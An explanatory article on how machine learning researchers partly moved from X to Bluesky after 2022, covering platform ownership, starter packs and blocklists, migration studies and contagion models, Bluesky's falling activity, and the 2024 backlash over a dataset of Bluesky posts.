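# The move of machine learning researchers from X to Bluesky and the splitting of research discussion

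## How machine learning research came to be discussed on Twitter, and what replaced it

X, called Twitter until July 2023, is a social network on which people publish short posts and follow one another. During the 2010s it became the main public meeting place for many academic fields, including machine learning. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and changed how it handled moderation, ranking and blocking. Many academics then opened accounts on Mastodon, Threads and, above all, Bluesky. Machine learning researchers did so unevenly, and in 2026 much of the discussion among AI laboratories still takes place on X.

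Nobody appears to have counted AI researchers' accounts across these platforms. Most available figures cover academics in general, and a few cover computer scientists.

### What researchers used Twitter for

A researcher with a new paper typically posted a link to it on Twitter and a few posts explaining the main result. Colleagues shared the link, asked questions and raised objections, and anyone could read the exchange. In *‘Huge influx’ of neuroscientists migrates to Bluesky*, a November 2024 news report in The Transmitter, Nicole Rust, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, recalled that people also debated how to judge graduate applications and manage a lab. Kevin Mitchell, a geneticist at Trinity College Dublin, met physicists, philosophers and computer scientists on Twitter whom he would not otherwise have met. Charan Ranganath of the University of California, Davis, recruited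 two postdoctoral researchers through it.

People in computing tell stories similar to those of the neuroscientists. Lockwood, a specialist in supercomputing, used Twitter and an older chat system as a materials science student to learn enough to get a first job in the field. His next two employers noticed him through his posts, and a conversation that began in 2020 led to a job at Microsoft in 2022. People whose careers depended on the site had a lot to lose by leaving. Kelsey Nemec, a postdoctoral fellow in Seattle, told The Transmitter that she had stayed so long because "you'd truly miss out on things if you weren't on it."

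Machine learning researchers also depended on Twitter because of how their field publishes. Its main venues are conferences, and their peer review takes months. Many authors don't wait for it before posting their papers on arXiv, a free online repository that does not carry out peer review, and publicizing them. A paper at this stage is called a preprint. Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024) write in *Position* that the field moves so fast that many papers are out of date by the time of the conference that accepted them.

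Conferences have disagreed about how much authors may publicize papers under review, because reviewers are not supposed to know whose paper they are judging. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) described the rules at the time. NeurIPS and ICML, two of the leading machine learning conferences, let authors post their papers online during review. CVPR, a computer vision conference, banned authors from advertising their submissions on social media during that period. The Association for Computational Linguistics forbade authors from posting their papers online from a month before the submission deadline until review was over.

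Researchers often miss arXiv papers on topics close to their own. Rastogi and colleagues asked reviewers at ICML in 2021 whether they had come across papers that were already online outside the reviewing process, for instance on arXiv, on social media or in a seminar. The reviewers worked on related topics, so they were the natural audience for these papers. They had seen about 11% of the papers from the ten top-ranked institutions and about 7% of those from other institutions.

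The leading conferences were accepting thousands of papers, so a few people on Twitter selected papers for everyone else. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, tweeted a selection of new arXiv papers, and HackerNoon's *Training a neural network to keep up with the latest ML papers* describes an attempt to train a program to make the same choices. Later the accounts of AK and Aran Komatsuzaki took on this role. Weissburg and colleagues looked for accounts that regularly shared new preprints, had a large audience and did not mainly promote their owners' work, and found only these two. Between December 2018 and October 2023, AK shared more than 9,000 papers and Komatsuzaki more than 1,200. They shared half of the papers within 24 hours of their appearance on arXiv, and 95% within a week.

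The same study compared each shared paper with a similar one from the same venue and year, by authors of similar standing. The papers AK shared had a median of 24 citations, against 14 for the comparison group, and those Komatsuzaki shared had 31, against 12. The two may simply have picked papers that would have been widely cited anyway. Peer reviewers had scored the shared papers no higher than the others, which counts against that explanation, but only 939 pairs had scores to compare, and a review score is a poor measure of how much excitement a paper will cause. Correcting statistically for hidden differences between the papers reduced the effect but did not remove it. Randomized trials outside machine learning, which Weissburg and colleagues cite, found no significant link between tweets and citations. The two accounts very probably influenced what the field read, but how many citations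 they added is much less certain.

Regular readers noticed quickly when people began to leave. Less than a month after Musk's purchase, *The Machine Learning Community is Moving to Mastodon* (Goodson, 2022) listed people's new addresses. Goodson helped to organize the London Machine Learning Meetup and kept up with the field by following more than 150 Twitter accounts, many of which were moving. But the headline was premature. Russell Poldrack, a psychologist at Stanford, later told The Transmitter that "the community was too small" on the early alternatives. He was speaking of neuroscientists, who went on to move in larger numbers.

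### How the four platforms differ

X, Mastodon, Bluesky and Threads are similar to use, but their owners have little in common. Musk controls X through SpaceX, his rocket company. X merged with his AI company, xAI, in March 2025, and xAI became part of SpaceX in February 2026 (Hutchinson, *SpaceX rebrands as SpaceXAI*, 2026). Musk held 85.1% of the voting power in SpaceX when it published its plans to go public in May 2026 (Axios, *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out*, 2026). In July, xAI was renamed SpaceXAI (Moon, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, 2026). Researchers at other AI companies who announce their work on X are therefore using a competitor's platform, and Hutchinson notes that X supplies that competitor with data.

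Threads belongs to Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram and itself a developer of AI models.

Bluesky began in 2019 as a project inside Twitter. By 2022 it was a separate public benefit company, a legal form for businesses that pursue a social purpose alongside profit. Fortune (2023) reported that Twitter had given it $13 million and that Musk cut ties after his takeover. Jay Graber led Bluesky until March 2026, when she announced in *A New Chapter for Bluesky* (2026) that she was moving to another role. *Bluesky has an official CEO again* (Moon, 2026) reports that her interim replacement, Toni Schneider, became the permanent chief executive in July. Carrigan, writing on a London School of Economics blog in October 2023, liked Bluesky best of the replacements for Twitter but pointed out that it had no business model. He also worried that academics were again handing their meeting place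 to a private firm.

Mastodon is free software that runs on many independent servers, and people on one server can follow people on another. The wider network of compatible servers is called the Fediverse. Mastodon's founder stepped down as chief executive in November 2025 and gave up ownership of the trademark (Rochko, *My next chapter with Mastodon*, 2025). Under the plan in Mastodon's *The future is ours to build together* (2025), a US non-profit is to hold the trademark until a new international association is ready to take it over.

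The platforms also differ in who chooses the posts that a reader sees. By default, X shows a feed that the company's ranking program assembles, with many posts from accounts the reader does not follow. Threads works in much the same way. *Our ideas about Packs* (Joy, 2025), by Mastodon's head of design, describes Mastodon's timeline as chronological and limited to accounts the reader has chosen to follow. Bluesky gives new users two feeds. Following shows posts from accounts they follow, and Discover shows posts that Bluesky selects. Users can also add custom feeds or make one of them their home page. A program selects the posts in each custom feed, and anyone can write and host one. Lockwood runs a custom feed for supercomputing, and by late 2023 Carrigan was following academics' feeds for sociology and for science and technology studies. A good custom feed can show a paper to people who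 have never heard of its author.

Mastodon is harder for newcomers than X or Threads. X and Threads can show them recommended posts immediately, and Threads also lets people carry over the accounts they follow on Instagram. On Mastodon, someone who follows nobody sees a mostly blank page, which Joy calls the "empty feed problem." Newcomers also have to choose a server. In an interview with Meyer (2024), Graber compared Bluesky to a hotel where everyone enters through one lobby and only the curious need to explore the wings.

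Bluesky introduced starter packs in June 2024 to help newcomers fill their empty feeds. A starter pack is a shared list that lets someone follow up to 150 related accounts at once. It can also include up to three custom feeds (Bluesky, 2024). The pack's creator shares a link, which people can use to join Bluesky or, if they already have an account, to find a new community. Neuroscientists soon had packs for many of their subfields.

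The maker of a popular starter pack influences whom newcomers hear from. Adleyba and Varol (2026), in *Who Belongs Together?*, retrieved 273,524 packs and found that only about 1% had attracted five or more users. Those packs had a median of 59 members, who posted about more similar things than other accounts on the same broad topic and were more likely to follow one another back. Adleyba and Varol cite an earlier study that attributed up to 43% of a day's new follows to starter packs at their peak and found that the people listed gained followers. Researchers left out of the popular pack for their field therefore start at a disadvantage in gaining followers.

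Other platforms have copied the idea. According to The Next Web's *Mastodon adds email newsletters*, Threads has its own version, and Mastodon released one called Collections in June 2026. A collection can include up to 25 profiles, and people can remove themselves from it.

Bluesky users also share blocklists, which let subscribers mute or block every account listed. Only a list's creator can decide who is on it, according to Bluesky's technical documentation page *User lists*, so one person can hide an author from every subscriber, including those who have never read anything by that author. Muting hides an account from the subscriber's view and is private. Blocks are public records. The app does not show people who has blocked them, but a developer could work it out, according to AT Protocol's *Why are blocks on Bluesky public?* Bluesky users can also subscribe to labels that other people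 attach to accounts and posts. The digital rights group EFF compares this labeling to Block Together, a tool that Twitter used to support.

Someone who changes platforms leaves behind a follow graph, the network of who follows whom, and has to build another. Many people avoid this by multi-homing, or keeping active accounts on two or more platforms. *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration* (Quelle, Denker and colleagues, 2025) tracked 276,431 academics in all fields. By early 2025, fewer than one in five of those who had joined Bluesky had deleted their X account.

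X and Threads are far larger than Bluesky. X had about 550 million monthly users in March 2026, according to Social Media Today, citing SpaceX's filing. Threads had more than 147 million daily users by October. Rojas (2026) reports in *A decentralized rival gained 10 million users in two months* that Bluesky's monthly active users had fallen by more than half from their peak. Bluesky registrations still kept rising, reaching 48.0 million accounts on December 2, 2026, according to bskycheck's *Bluesky statistics*. These figures don't show whether X or Threads is larger, because the X figure is monthly and the Threads figure is daily. None of them counts researchers separately.

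### The events that set off departures

People left X in bursts. *The Rise of Bluesky* (Seckin, Silva and colleagues, 2025) tracked activity on Bluesky from August 2023 to February 2025 and linked its growth to four events in 2024. The table also includes the earlier purchase of Twitter. Its last column describes users in general, not academics specifically.

| Date | Event | What followed |
|---|---|---|
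| October 27, 2022 | Musk completes his purchase of Twitter | Early departures, many of them to Mastodon |
| February 6, 2024 | Bluesky drops its invitation codes and opens to everyone | A jump in new accounts, most of them using Japanese |
| August 30, 2024 | Brazil suspends X after a court order; the ban ends on October 8 | Nearly half a million new Bluesky accounts, the great majority using Portuguese |
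| October 16, 2024 | X announces that people will be able to see the posts of users who have blocked them. It also announces terms of service, in force from November 15, that allow AI training on all content | A wave of new Bluesky accounts, mostly using English |
| November 5, 2024 | Donald Trump, with Musk's support, wins the US presidential election | A longer-lasting rise in new Bluesky accounts; more than 115,000 people deactivate X accounts the next day |

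(The paper by Seckin and colleagues puts the election on November 4, a day early.)

More than a year separates the first two rows, so most people could not get into Bluesky when dissatisfaction with Musk's Twitter first ran high. Carrigan reports that in October 2023 each user still received only one invitation code a week to give away, and Lockwood thinks Bluesky missed a major opportunity because of its long waiting list. A departure also need not last. Seckin and colleagues judge that most users in the Brazilian wave probably went back once the ban ended.

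By November 2024 people had several reasons to leave X. Some neuroscientists told The Transmitter that they objected to bots, advertising and weaker moderation, and some objected to Musk's politics. Poldrack deleted all 9,000 of his posts because of X's new terms on AI training.

Some scientists who welcomed the move still wondered about the people they were leaving behind on X. Mitchell feared that everyone was "retreating to the ivory tower." Surya Ganguli argued on Bluesky that scientists had to use X to make the case for public research funding, because people were questioning it there. Rust, who planned to post on both platforms, pointed out that policymakers and the general public were still on X, but she did not think any scientist had a duty to stay.

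Researchers who publish alignment papers face the same problem. These papers study how to make AI systems do what people intend, or how to detect when they do not. Other safety researchers will probably hear of a new paper anyway, but its authors may also want to reach the engineers who build the systems, the officials who might regulate them and the people who doubt that there is much danger. If those readers no longer share a platform, it is unclear which of them will still see the paper.

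## How many researchers moved, and how the moves spread

The best figures come from a study of 276,431 academics by Quelle and colleagues, first published in 2025 as *Why Academics Are Leaving Twitter for Bluesky* and revised in February 2026 as *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration*. They counted academics as having moved if they had opened a Bluesky account, whether or not they used it. By that definition, 18% had moved by late 2024. Among academics who had used X at all since the start of 2024, the share was 27%. The 27% is more useful for judging how X's regular users behaved, because the 18% includes people whose accounts had been inactive for years.

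### How the study matched accounts

Quelle and colleagues started from an existing list of scholars on Twitter, which included their publication records. For each scholar they had a name, a profile description, a list of contacts and an archive of posts. Bluesky makes most of the same information public, so they downloaded 16.7 million profiles and looked for the same people.

Matching every scholar against every Bluesky account would have taken more than four trillion comparisons, so a program first shortlisted at most 30 accounts for each scholar, using similar names, usernames and profile descriptions. It ignored titles such as "Dr" and "Prof." A small language model then checked whether any shortlisted account belonged to the scholar.

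To train and test this system, people who knew both platforms searched Bluesky by hand for the owners of 1,500 randomly chosen Twitter profiles and found 267. The shortlists contained the right account in about 93% of these cases. The language model scored 0.92 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes both missed and false matches. The hand search also provides a check on the main result, since it found 17.8% of the owners. Both methods would tend to miss people who joined Bluesky under a pseudonym, so the true share is probably somewhat higher.

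The date of the list of Bluesky accounts is less clear. The 2025 version of the paper gives the cut-off as November 31, 2024, a date that does not exist, and the revised version gives December 10. Scire (2024), in Nieman Lab, put Bluesky at close to 16 million users on November 14. By December it had passed 25 million, according to ABC News' *Bluesky finds with growth comes growing pains — and bots*. A list of 16.7 million accounts therefore fits mid-November better than either version's date. If the list dates from then, the study missed some of the academics who joined after the US presidential election.

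### Computer scientists and people who post about AI

Academics in the arts and humanities were about twice as likely to move as those in engineering and computer science, which the study grouped together (31.3% versus 15.7%). The rate was 26.8% in the social sciences, 14.6% in the physical sciences, and 13.3% in medicine and health. The study has no separate figure for machine learning, and its sample is unlikely to include engineers at AI companies who do not publish.

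In the same study, academics who had posted about AI were 4.7 percentage points more likely to move than comparable academics who had not. This made AI one of the topics most strongly associated with moving, which seems to conflict with the previous result.

The two findings are compatible, partly because "posting about AI" is a very broad category. A single post containing one of the study's AI keywords was enough to qualify, so the category would include both a historian who once complained about AI-written essays and a professor who trains language models and posts about them every day.

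Researchers who post about AI were 4.7 percentage points more likely to move, but this figure is an average over all fields. It does not establish that machine learning researchers who post about AI were more likely to move than their colleagues. Even if the same difference held within every field, computer scientists as a whole could still move less often than other researchers. Suppose, using invented rates, that 14% of computer scientists who never mention AI move, along with 18.7% of those who do. If a little over a third of computer scientists mention it, 15.7% of the field moves. If the corresponding rates in the humanities are 30% and 34.7%, computer scientists move about half as often as humanities researchers.

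The low rate in computing may have little to do with computing itself. After Quelle and colleagues adjusted for other characteristics, such as country and activity on Twitter, computer scientists were only 0.3 points less likely to move than academics in the baseline field, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Social scientists were still 3.8 points more likely to move than the baseline. Country mattered at least as much as field. Academics in Finland and France were 6.5 and 5.7 points more likely to move, respectively, than those in the baseline country. But all these characteristics together explained only 12% of the variation in who moved, so they do not reliably predict whether any one person moved.

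Academic standing made little difference to who moved to Bluesky. Use of Twitter was a better predictor, especially while Bluesky still required an invitation code. Researchers who joined in that period had 59% more Twitter followers, 62% more posts and 13% fewer citations than those who joined later.

### Most people who moved kept their X accounts

Of the academics who opened a Bluesky account, 18.6% had deleted their X account, compared with 11.5% of those who did not open one. More than four in five of those who joined Bluesky kept both accounts.

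These percentages also imply that most of the academics who deleted their X accounts did not move to Bluesky, or at least that the study could not find them there. About 9,300 of those who moved had deleted their X accounts, compared with about 26,000 of the much larger group who had not moved. Some of the 26,000 may have chosen Mastodon or Threads, and others may have given up on this kind of social network, so anyone who publicizes papers on both X and Bluesky will still miss them.

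Some people keep an old profile without using it, so that nobody else can take the name or in case they need to contact someone. The share of movers who were multi-homing, meaning active on both platforms, must therefore be lower than 81%, but these figures do not show how much lower.

### Evidence that people followed their contacts

Academics tended to join Bluesky soon after people they knew, but this does not prove that they influenced one another. People who follow each other often have similar politics and jobs and read the same news about Musk, so two friends might each decide to leave X on the same evening without discussing it.

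Brazil's suspension of X in August 2024 offered a way to test whether scholars joined Bluesky because their contacts did or because they and their contacts had similar tastes. The court order gave scholars in Brazil a strong reason to join Bluesky, but their contacts abroad could still use X. If those contacts became more likely to join after the Brazilians did, shared tastes would be a poor explanation, because a court had prompted the Brazilians' move. Researchers call such an outside event a natural experiment because it partly mimics random assignment to groups. Quelle and colleagues count the episode as evidence that contacts influence each other.

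The Brazilian episode was small, though. On August 31, 153 academics in the sample joined Bluesky, and about 58 of them (38%) had Brazilian affiliations. The episode was also unusual because people abroad could not reach their Brazilian contacts on X for more than five weeks, which gave them a practical reason to follow those contacts to Bluesky. Most academics who move keep their X accounts, so their contacts can still read them there and have less reason to join Bluesky.

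The other main piece of evidence comes from matching scholars day by day. For each day, Quelle and colleagues paired each scholar who had a contact who had recently moved with a scholar who had no such contact but had been about equally likely to have one. They estimated that likelihood from 225 characteristics, including country, field, political posts and number of followers. They also accounted for what each scholar's contacts were like and how many of them had already moved a week earlier. This matching makes it more likely that a difference in what the two scholars did next came from the contact's move.

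The chance of joining Bluesky doubled within a day of a contact's move, and the effect faded within a week. About 50,000 of the scholars moved over nearly two years, so on an average day roughly one in 4,000 of those remaining joined Bluesky. Even doubled, that chance was only one in 2,000. But most people follow many others, and an average scholar in the sample had about 27 days on which someone they followed had moved the day before.

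Matching can only account for characteristics that researchers can measure. If two colleagues agree to open accounts the same week, their moves will look like contagion even though neither saw the other move first. The matches are also less convincing for people with many departing contacts. When more than three of the accounts a scholar followed had moved within a week, a statistical model could distinguish that scholar from the rest almost perfectly, so any close match must have been an unusual person. The estimate for a single contact's move is more reliable.

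### What the revision changed

In the 2025 version of the paper, Quelle and colleagues used different comparisons. For each scholar who moved, they picked one follower and one equally similar scholar who was not a follower, then checked which of the two moved in the following week. They used a separate model of timing to compare the influence of the accounts a scholar followed with that of the scholar's own followers.

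The 2025 version's most prominent finding, based on that model, was that the accounts people follow matter more than ten times as much as their followers, though this holds only for the period when Bluesky required invitations. A ten-point rise in the share of followed accounts moving on a given day then raised a scholar's own risk of moving that day by 3.9%, compared with 0.37% for the same rise among followers. After Bluesky opened to everyone, the model's estimates imply increases of about 1.6% and 0.3%, so followed accounts mattered about five times as much. Some of the earlier gap may have come from invitation codes, if people got them from the accounts they followed.

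The revision added the Brazilian comparison and the daily matching, which give stronger evidence of cause and effect. It also tested followed accounts, followers and mutual contacts separately. The new title emphasizes simple contagion most.

If the earlier finding about followed accounts holds for machine learning, researchers choose a platform mainly based on where they get their news. Those who rely on accounts that announce new papers would have little reason to leave X while those accounts stay there, even if many of their own readers have gone.

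### Simple and complex contagion

Researchers who study how behavior spreads distinguish simple contagion from complex contagion. In simple contagion, each adopter a person knows independently raises their chance of adopting the behavior, as with catching a cold. In complex contagion, a person adopts it only after several contacts, or a certain share of them, have done so. Someone might refuse to learn a new messaging app for one friend but agree once most of the family uses it.

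Under simple contagion, if each contact's move gives a person an independent chance *b* of moving, the chance that the person has moved after *m* contacts have is 1 − (1 − *b*)^*m*. Under complex contagion, a person with *k* contacts moves once the share who have moved, *m*/*k*, reaches that person's threshold.

A hypothetical researcher follows 100 people. In the simple version, each contact who moves adds a 2% chance that the researcher will move too. In the complex version, the researcher moves once 30 contacts have moved.

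| Contacts who have moved | Simple contagion, 2% per contact | Complex contagion, 30% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18% | Stays |
| 20 | 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33% | Stays |
| 30 | 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45% | Moves |

Now suppose that 80 of the 100 contacts work at AI laboratories and stay on X, while the other 20 work at universities. If half of the university contacts move, the researcher has an 18% chance of moving under simple contagion. If all 20 move, the chance is 33%. Under complex contagion the researcher never moves, because at most 20% of the contacts move, which is below the threshold. If a humanities scholar has 100 contacts and they move at that field's rate of 31%, the scholar has about a 47% chance of moving under simple contagion and certainly moves under complex contagion.

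Most of the evidence favors simple contagion as the main process. In the 2025 version, Quelle and colleagues simulated moves across the real follow graph, with different people following different rules. They trained a program to recognize each rule from traces such as how many contacts had already moved, then applied it to the real moves. It classified 66.7% as simple contagion, only 4.5% as complex contagion, 16.2% as responses to outside shocks such as the US election, and 12.6% as moves with no visible outside reason.

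These shares are less certain than they look because the program learned from simulated people, and nobody knows which rule each real person followed. The 66.7% is the share of real moves that resembled simple contagion in the simulation.

The revised paper adds a test that does not depend on the simulation. Under simple contagion, people with many connections should move earlier because they have more chances to pick up the idea from others. They did, but the correlation was modest (−0.21 across 49,533 scholars). Invitation codes could also explain some of this, since well-connected people probably got them more easily.

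For academics, contagion on ordinary days seems to have mattered more than dramatic events. Quelle and colleagues identified five bursts, which together accounted for only 16% of moves. The days after the US election alone accounted for 12%. Two of the other bursts came in 2023, when Twitter limited how many posts people could read and when X's leadership suggested charging everyone a monthly fee. But if the list of Bluesky accounts does end in mid-November 2024, the study understates the election's effect.

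Simple contagion makes it harder to explain why so much discussion among AI laboratories stayed on X. Suppose the 80 laboratory researchers in the example all follow one another, and one of them moves to Bluesky. Each of the other 79 then has a 2% chance of moving too, so about 1.6 more move on average. Those moves would set off others, and much of the group would soon have Bluesky accounts. The chain dies out only if the chance per contact is below about 1.3%.

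A small difference in how attractive Bluesky is could therefore decide whether a whole community moves. Hostility to AI on Bluesky might be enough to prevent such a move among machine learning researchers. Laboratory researchers may also have opened accounts, as simple contagion would predict, and then hardly used them. The study by Quelle and colleagues would count them as having moved.

### The earlier move to Mastodon

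Academics had already tried once to leave Twitter together. In *The Failed Migration of Academic Twitter*, Wang, Koneru and Rajtmajer (2024) followed 7,542 scholars who had added their names to a public list of academics on Mastodon by early November 2022. That month, 7,505 of them posted on Mastodon, but by October 2023 the monthly number had fallen by about two-thirds, to 2,398.

About half of the scholars had given a Twitter username, and Wang and colleagues traced 3,131 of them. Of these, 79.7% posted on X after November 1, 2023, a year after the move began. Another 10.4% had locked their accounts, often leaving a message that directed people to Mastodon. Only 7.4% had stopped posting publicly on X and kept up a long-term presence on Mastodon. The scholars had volunteered for a public list in the first weeks of the move, so they were probably keener on Mastodon than most academics.

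The 80% for Mastodon counts only people who were still posting on X, while the 81% of academics who joined Bluesky and kept their X accounts includes people who don't use those accounts. The similar percentages therefore don't show that the two moves went equally badly.

Wang and colleagues describe the network of scholars on Mastodon as well connected, but those connections were not enough to keep them there. Those with many followers on Twitter were more likely to stop posting on Mastodon, while those who quickly gained followers on Mastodon were less likely to stop. A large audience is hard to rebuild, and people who had one on Twitter had the most to lose by neglecting it.

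Among information security researchers, many of whom gathered on their field's own server, infosec.exchange, 40.9% stayed active for most of the year, compared with roughly a quarter of scholars overall. Across all fields, scholars on servers devoted to a topic were about 16% less likely to become inactive at any given time than those on general servers. Wang and colleagues think a server for a single field may give people a stronger sense of belonging, but people who join one may also have been more determined to stay from the start. The information security example still suggests that an interest in computing did not keep researchers from settling on a new platform.

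### What scientists on Bluesky said about X

Results from one survey are much more favorable to Bluesky. For *Scientists No Longer Find Twitter Professionally Useful, and Have Switched to Bluesky*, Shiffman and Wester (2025) surveyed 813 scientists, science communicators and science educators. Of these, 39.9% had deleted their X accounts, 48.0% still had one but used it much less or not at all, and 11.4% were still actively using X.

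Most respondents thought X had become much less useful for their work since the change of ownership. Among those who had used it to meet others in their field, 76.4% said so, as did 66.9% of those who had used it to keep up with new research. Majorities also found Bluesky more useful than X for each professional task in the survey.

The survey's main limitation is that only people already using Bluesky could answer, which excluded anyone who had left or never joined. Shiffman and Wester acknowledge this and say they wanted to understand people who had switched, not measure how many had. Their results therefore cannot support the claim in their title about scientists in general.

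They also recruited people through Shiffman's accounts on the two platforms. Shiffman had publicly advised scientists to abandon X, and people who followed that advice were presumably more likely to see the survey and want to answer it. The share of respondents who had deleted their X accounts was more than twice the 18.6% that Quelle and colleagues found among academics who had joined Bluesky, which suggests that the survey reached the people most committed to leaving X.

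The answers are more useful as evidence of how people came to move. Respondents most often heard about Bluesky by seeing others discuss it on other platforms (61.2%), and 47.1% had a recommendation from a friend or colleague. When asked to give their own reasons for joining, 43.5% mentioned an invitation or recommendation from another scientist, or said that the scientific community had moved, while 30.0% mentioned a dislike of Musk.

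These answers fit contagion between contacts, but they don't show whether it was simple or complex. Joining on one colleague's recommendation sounds like simple contagion. Someone who joins because "academics are there now en masse" seems to have waited until enough people had moved, which is closer to complex contagion.

### Bluesky's decline since late 2024

Bluesky's monthly mobile users fell from about 22.1 million at the end of 2024 to 10.7 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from Similarweb, which estimates website and app use, reported in *Bluesky lost half its active users* (Lagidze, 2026). Registrations still grew from 25 million to 41 million during 2025, according to Bluesky's *2025 Transparency Report Overview*.

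The number of registered accounts can keep rising while a platform loses active users, because it still includes most people who have stopped visiting. In *Bluesky tappar användare*, a post on a Swedish blog about social networks, Anders_S (2026) adds that some decline in activity is normal after a surge. Every newcomer counts as active at first, but most never make a habit of visiting. When fewer new people arrive, there are too few to replace those who stop.

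Other trackers also show large falls, but their totals differ. EMARKETER's *As engagement declines, Bluesky reconsiders X playbook for Reddit-style communities* reports the figures for daily posters and those from Comscore, another measurement firm. The bskycharts figures come from an undated forum post, *Bluesky falls below 5 million monthly active users, marking a 67% decline*, and are the least reliable of the four.

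| Source of the figures | What it counts | Earlier figure | Later figure | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarweb | People using the mobile app in a month, worldwide | 22.1 million, end of 2024 | 10.7 million, April to June 2026 | 52% |
| Comscore | Mobile visitors in the United States | 2.7 million, June 2025 | 1.5 million, March 2026 | 44% |
| Tracker by a former Bluesky engineering lead | Accounts that post on a given day | 1.4 million, late 2024 | About 600,000, in 2026 | 57% |
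| bskycharts | Accounts active in a month | 15.1 million at the peak | Under 5 million, about a year later | 67% |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the trackers measure. Bluesky's posts, likes and follows are public, so anyone can count the accounts behind them. Reading leaves no public record, so these counts miss people who only read. Similarweb tries to include those people, but its mobile figures miss anyone who uses Bluesky in a browser. Many accounts with public activity do not post. In the week of November 9, 2026, bskycheck's *Bluesky this week* (2026) recorded 2.74 million active accounts, of which 1.29 million posted.

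Similarweb and Comscore also have to estimate their totals because they lack access to the company's records. Daring Fireball's *Bluesky’s Active User Base Is Shrinking* (2026) compares such figures to pre-election opinion polls. It adds that even if Bluesky had three times as many users as Similarweb estimates, it would still be about a tenth of the size of X or Threads. These firms' estimates can differ widely. In Platformer's *Are the Twitter clones in trouble?*, one firm estimates that Threads' daily users are down 61% from their peak, while another predicts growth of nearly 20% in 2026. Meta called the first firm's report "objectively false."

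The figure of 22.1 million may be too high. Bluesky had about 25 million registered accounts at the time, so nearly nine in ten would have had to use the mobile app within a month. Similarweb's own estimate in late 2024 also seems to have been much lower. ABC News reported then that Bluesky had gained 7.6 million monthly app users in November, an increase of 295% on October, which implies a total of about 10 million. December's total was probably higher, because many people joined in the second half of November. If the starting figure is too high, the true fall in app users is smaller than half. Counts of public activity, which do not depend on Similarweb, also show a steep decline.

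The millions of missing users cannot have moved to independent servers. Anders_S points out that people who move their Bluesky accounts to a server run by someone else, such as Eurosky in Europe, disappear from the count for Bluesky's own servers. But Eurosky hosted only about 40,000 accounts in one week of November 2026, according to bskycheck, and about 3% of that week's new accounts chose an independent host.

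None of these trackers can show whether academics left at the same rate as everyone else. Quelle and colleagues found that scholars stayed active longer if they had re-followed more of their old Twitter contacts. They were active on about 15 more days for every additional ten percentage points of their academic contacts that they recovered. The contacts may not be why they stayed, because enthusiastic users may have put more effort into finding people. Still, a machine learning researcher whose contacts had stayed on X would have had few of them to follow on Bluesky.

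## Why many AI researchers did not settle on Bluesky

Hostility toward AI on Bluesky was real and sometimes vicious, and people often cite it to explain why AI researchers stayed on X. It is harder to establish how many researchers it drove away, because staff at AI laboratories do not seem to have moved to Bluesky in large numbers in the first place.

### The dataset dispute of November 2024

On November 26, 2024, Daniel van Strien, a machine learning librarian at Hugging Face, announced a dataset of one million public Bluesky posts. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for anyone to download. The posts came from Bluesky's firehose, a live stream of public activity that any developer can read. According to 404 Media's *Someone Made a Dataset of One Million Bluesky Posts* (2024), each entry showed who had written the post and when, and the dataset's stated purpose was machine learning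 research.

Hundreds of people replied angrily. In *A Spark of the Anti-AI Backlash (on Bluesky)*, Eugene Yan, who writes about machine learning, describes profanity, accusations of theft, calls for legal action and death threats. Yan says van Strien took the data down within 12 hours. Van Strien admitted having "violated principles of transparency and consent in data collection" in an apology time-stamped about twelve and a half hours after the announcement and reproduced in Neowin's *Bluesky may not train AI on your posts, but others can*.

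Larger collections soon replaced the first one. Within a day another developer had released a collection of two million Bluesky posts, and Bluesky suspended, then restored, that developer's account. A week after the original upload, 404 Media's *Your Bluesky Posts Are Probably In A Bunch of Datasets Now* reported collections of eight million and 298 million posts and at least six others. Some people made them partly to annoy Bluesky users. News of the dispute had reached X, and the description of the largest collection mocked anyone who might complain.

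Meanwhile, Bluesky users were adding Hugging Face staff to blocklists. Starter packs, which help newcomers find colleagues, also made it easy to block those colleagues as a group. The creator of one blocklist described its members as "the people who scraped one million posts," but had taken almost all the names from a starter pack called Hugging Face Folks.

People added Yan to blocklists too, and Yan responded by creating a blocklist of accounts that were both abusive and openly opposed to AI. Someone on that list shared it with about 20,000 followers. Strangers then left anti-AI comments under Yan's unrelated posts, including a Thanksgiving message, and some asked to be added to the list.

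Several people in AI told Yan or said publicly that they were losing interest in Bluesky. One had expected it to become "the next data twitter" and was now taking a break from it. Yan decided to keep using both platforms.

### How a blocklist cuts off a conversation

Suppose an illustrator makes a blocklist of people who work on AI and adds a graduate student who studies deception in language models. The list has no effect on the student until someone subscribes to it. Then a novelist finds the list and subscribes, choosing either to mute or to block everyone on it.

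| | If the novelist mutes the list | If the novelist blocks the list |
|---|---|---|
| What the novelist stops seeing | The student's posts and replies | The student's posts and replies |
| What the student stops seeing | Nothing | The novelist's posts, while logged in |
| Whether the student can reply to the novelist | Yes, but the novelist won't get a notification | No |
| Whether the student can find out | No | Yes, by visiting the novelist's profile |

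*Bluesky and the AT Protocol* (2024), a paper by the platform's developers, explains that blocking, unlike muting, works in both directions. Blocking also prevents likes, mentions and new follows, according to AT Protocol, though a blocked user can still read the blocker's public posts by logging out. It hides old replies without deleting them, and they reappear if the blocker lifts the block.

The illustrator can keep adding people to the list, and the novelist will automatically mute or block them too, even if the novelist never looks at the list again.

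Getting off the list is difficult because only the illustrator can remove a name. If the illustrator has also blocked everyone on it, the student cannot ask on Bluesky. The novelist could unsubscribe but has little reason to, since the student's posts no longer appear. The student can also complain to the company. Under a policy announced in April 2025, Bluesky hides lists that contain slurs, abusive terms or unproven allegations from everyone except their creators (Bluesky, 2025). But existing subscribers to a hidden list remain subscribed, so the student would stay blocked.

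Most blocks on Bluesky come from lists made by a small number of people. In *Open or Blocked Skies?*, Sokoto, Balduf and colleagues (2026) examined the public records of 34 million accounts in April 2025. They found 39,589 blocklists, more than half of which had no subscribers. About 15,000 people had created the others, which produced about 16 billion blocks, more than 100 times as many as users had made individually.

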